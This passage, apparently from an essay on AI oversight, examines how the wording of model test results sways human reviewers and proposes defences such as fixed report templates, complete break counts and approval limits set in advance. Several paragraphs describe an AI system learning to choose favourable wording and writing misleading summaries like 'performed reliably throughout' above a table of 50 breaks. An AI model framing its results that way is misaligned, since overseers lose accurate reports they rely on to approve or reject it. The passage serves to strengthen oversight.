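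If three reviewers each approve independently with probability p, a majority approves with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Suppose a change of wording raises p from 51.8% to 68.3%, the shift among the Geneva doctors who rated a new drug. The chance that a majority approves then rises from about 53% to 76%.

| Rule | Chance of approval, less favourable wording | More favourable wording | Gap in points |
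|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 51.8% | 68.3% | 16.5 |
| Majority of three | 52.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| Majority of five | 53.4% | 81.4% | 28.0 |
| All three must approve | 13.9% | 31.9% | 18.0 |

The calculation assumes that all the reviewers read the same wording, have the same chance of approving, and vote independently. It also assumes that wording affects opinions of an AI system as much as it affected doctors' opinions of a drug, which is the most doubtful assumption given the small effects in the AI experiments. If the reviewers always agreed, the panel would act like one person and the gap would be 16.5 points. Three people with similar training who discuss the case probably fall between independence and full agreement. With three copies of the same AI grader, the gap would be closer to that of one person.

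Majority voting widens the gap when each reviewer's chance of approving is close to 50%, as it is here, but narrows it in clearer cases. Suppose that only 5% of reviewers would approve an obviously unsafe model, and that the favourable wording shifts each reviewer's leaning by the same amount as before (0.43 standard deviations). About 11% would then approve, and the chance of a majority approving would rise from 0.7% to 3.5%. The panel would still reject the model nearly every time, but a wrong approval would be about five times as likely, which matters if one release could do serious harm.

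A company could also toss a coin to decide which wording each reviewer reads. Each reviewer would then approve about 60% of the time, and a majority of reviewers would approve about 65% of the time, whatever the report's author wanted. The wording would still affect each reviewer's judgment, but the author could no longer exploit that.

### The case for concern

The argument that overseers are vulnerable to framing has three premises: that expertise offers little protection, that someone with an interest in approval may choose the wording, and that changing an overseer's opinion changes their decision.

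The evidence for the first premise is good for choices between a sure option and a gamble. Framing affected accountants and philosophers no less than their comparison groups, and it also affected the developers in Graf-Vlachy's study. Chandramouli and Gernand also mention evidence of measurable biases in how engineering students estimate risk. Technical training in general is therefore a poor reason to expect someone to be immune to framing.

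Framing probably has less effect on an overseer who is rating a failure rate and knows what rate is normal. Basketball fans who knew the professional league well were much less affected by how a player's success rate was worded. An evaluator who has run the same test on twenty earlier models probably has similar protection, because she knows whether a 0.5% failure rate is high. She may lose that protection when the test is new, or when a new generation of models makes her old standard obsolete.

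The second premise is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it. An AI system that summarises its own test runs could choose between the two versions without intending to mislead anyone. If a developer trains a model on whether reviewers approve its reports, and approval again varies from 51.8% to 68.3% with the wording, the more favourable wording will earn a reward about a third more often for the same facts. Training will therefore tend to make that wording more common. A reader who knows this can discount the wording, as she would with any strategic speaker, but only if she knows who or what chose it.

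The third premise has the least support. Hunsicker and colleagues found a change in trust but no significant change in choice, and the oncologists revised their estimates but hardly any of their decisions. The bankruptcy judges did choose differently, but between two plans with the same expected value. Concern is therefore most justified when experts make close decisions from short reports.

### What overseers can do about it

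A technical expert may be affected by framing even if she can turn 99.5% into 0.5% in her head. The Geneva doctors and the bankruptcy judges could do the same arithmetic, and the wording still affected them. A report could print both figures, though their order can also act as a frame.

Overseers can also ask for the raw records, which is a better safeguard because they can then count the breaks themselves and check what the developer counted as one. A developer who reports only breaks that caused damage might turn 50 breaks into 5, a much larger distortion than any equivalent wording could produce. But reading a sample of the records is not enough when breaks are rare. In 100 randomly chosen runs of each model, an overseer would have an 82% chance of seeing no breaks from Model A and a 61% chance of seeing none from Model B. Overseers need a complete count, and for a million runs that means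 relying on software, possibly another AI model, to find the breaks.

Direct experience of a system doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who had received no performance figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% compared with an actual 17%. They still followed its bad advice more than the students who had been warned.

The most practical defence is to fix the report's format before testing begins, so that neither the developer nor the model chooses the wording. The template could require the number of runs, the number of breaks and the number of runs without one, always in the same order and taken directly from the logs. It could also include an icon array with 2 or 5 of 1,000 symbols marked. The organisation could tell reviewers in advance that they will have to explain how they reached their decision, although the evidence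 that accountability reduces framing effects is mixed. A fixed template can still favour approval or rejection, but it does so equally for every model, and the organisation can test its effect on reviewers and change it.

Even when a template fixes how figures are reported, the free text around them can still frame the results. If a model writes "performed reliably throughout" above a table that shows 50 breaks, reviewers may remember the sentence rather than the count. Organisations could have reviewers record a first verdict from the table before they see the model's summary.

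The last reply is that many oversight decisions are not close. A model that breaks its instructions in 20% of runs will fail under either description. An organisation can make more decisions clear by setting a limit in advance, such as no more than 3 violations per 1,000 runs. Model A then passes and Model B fails, however their results are worded. Framing can also affect the people who set the limit, since "at least 99.7% compliant" may sound stricter than "up to 3 violations per 1,000 runs". But they have time to compare both versions, and they can choose before anyone knows which model will benefit.

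Close cases may nevertheless be more common in AI oversight than in medicine or law, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it just meets the limit. To test whether wording affects overseers in such cases, researchers would need only about 135 reviewers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among the Geneva doctors.
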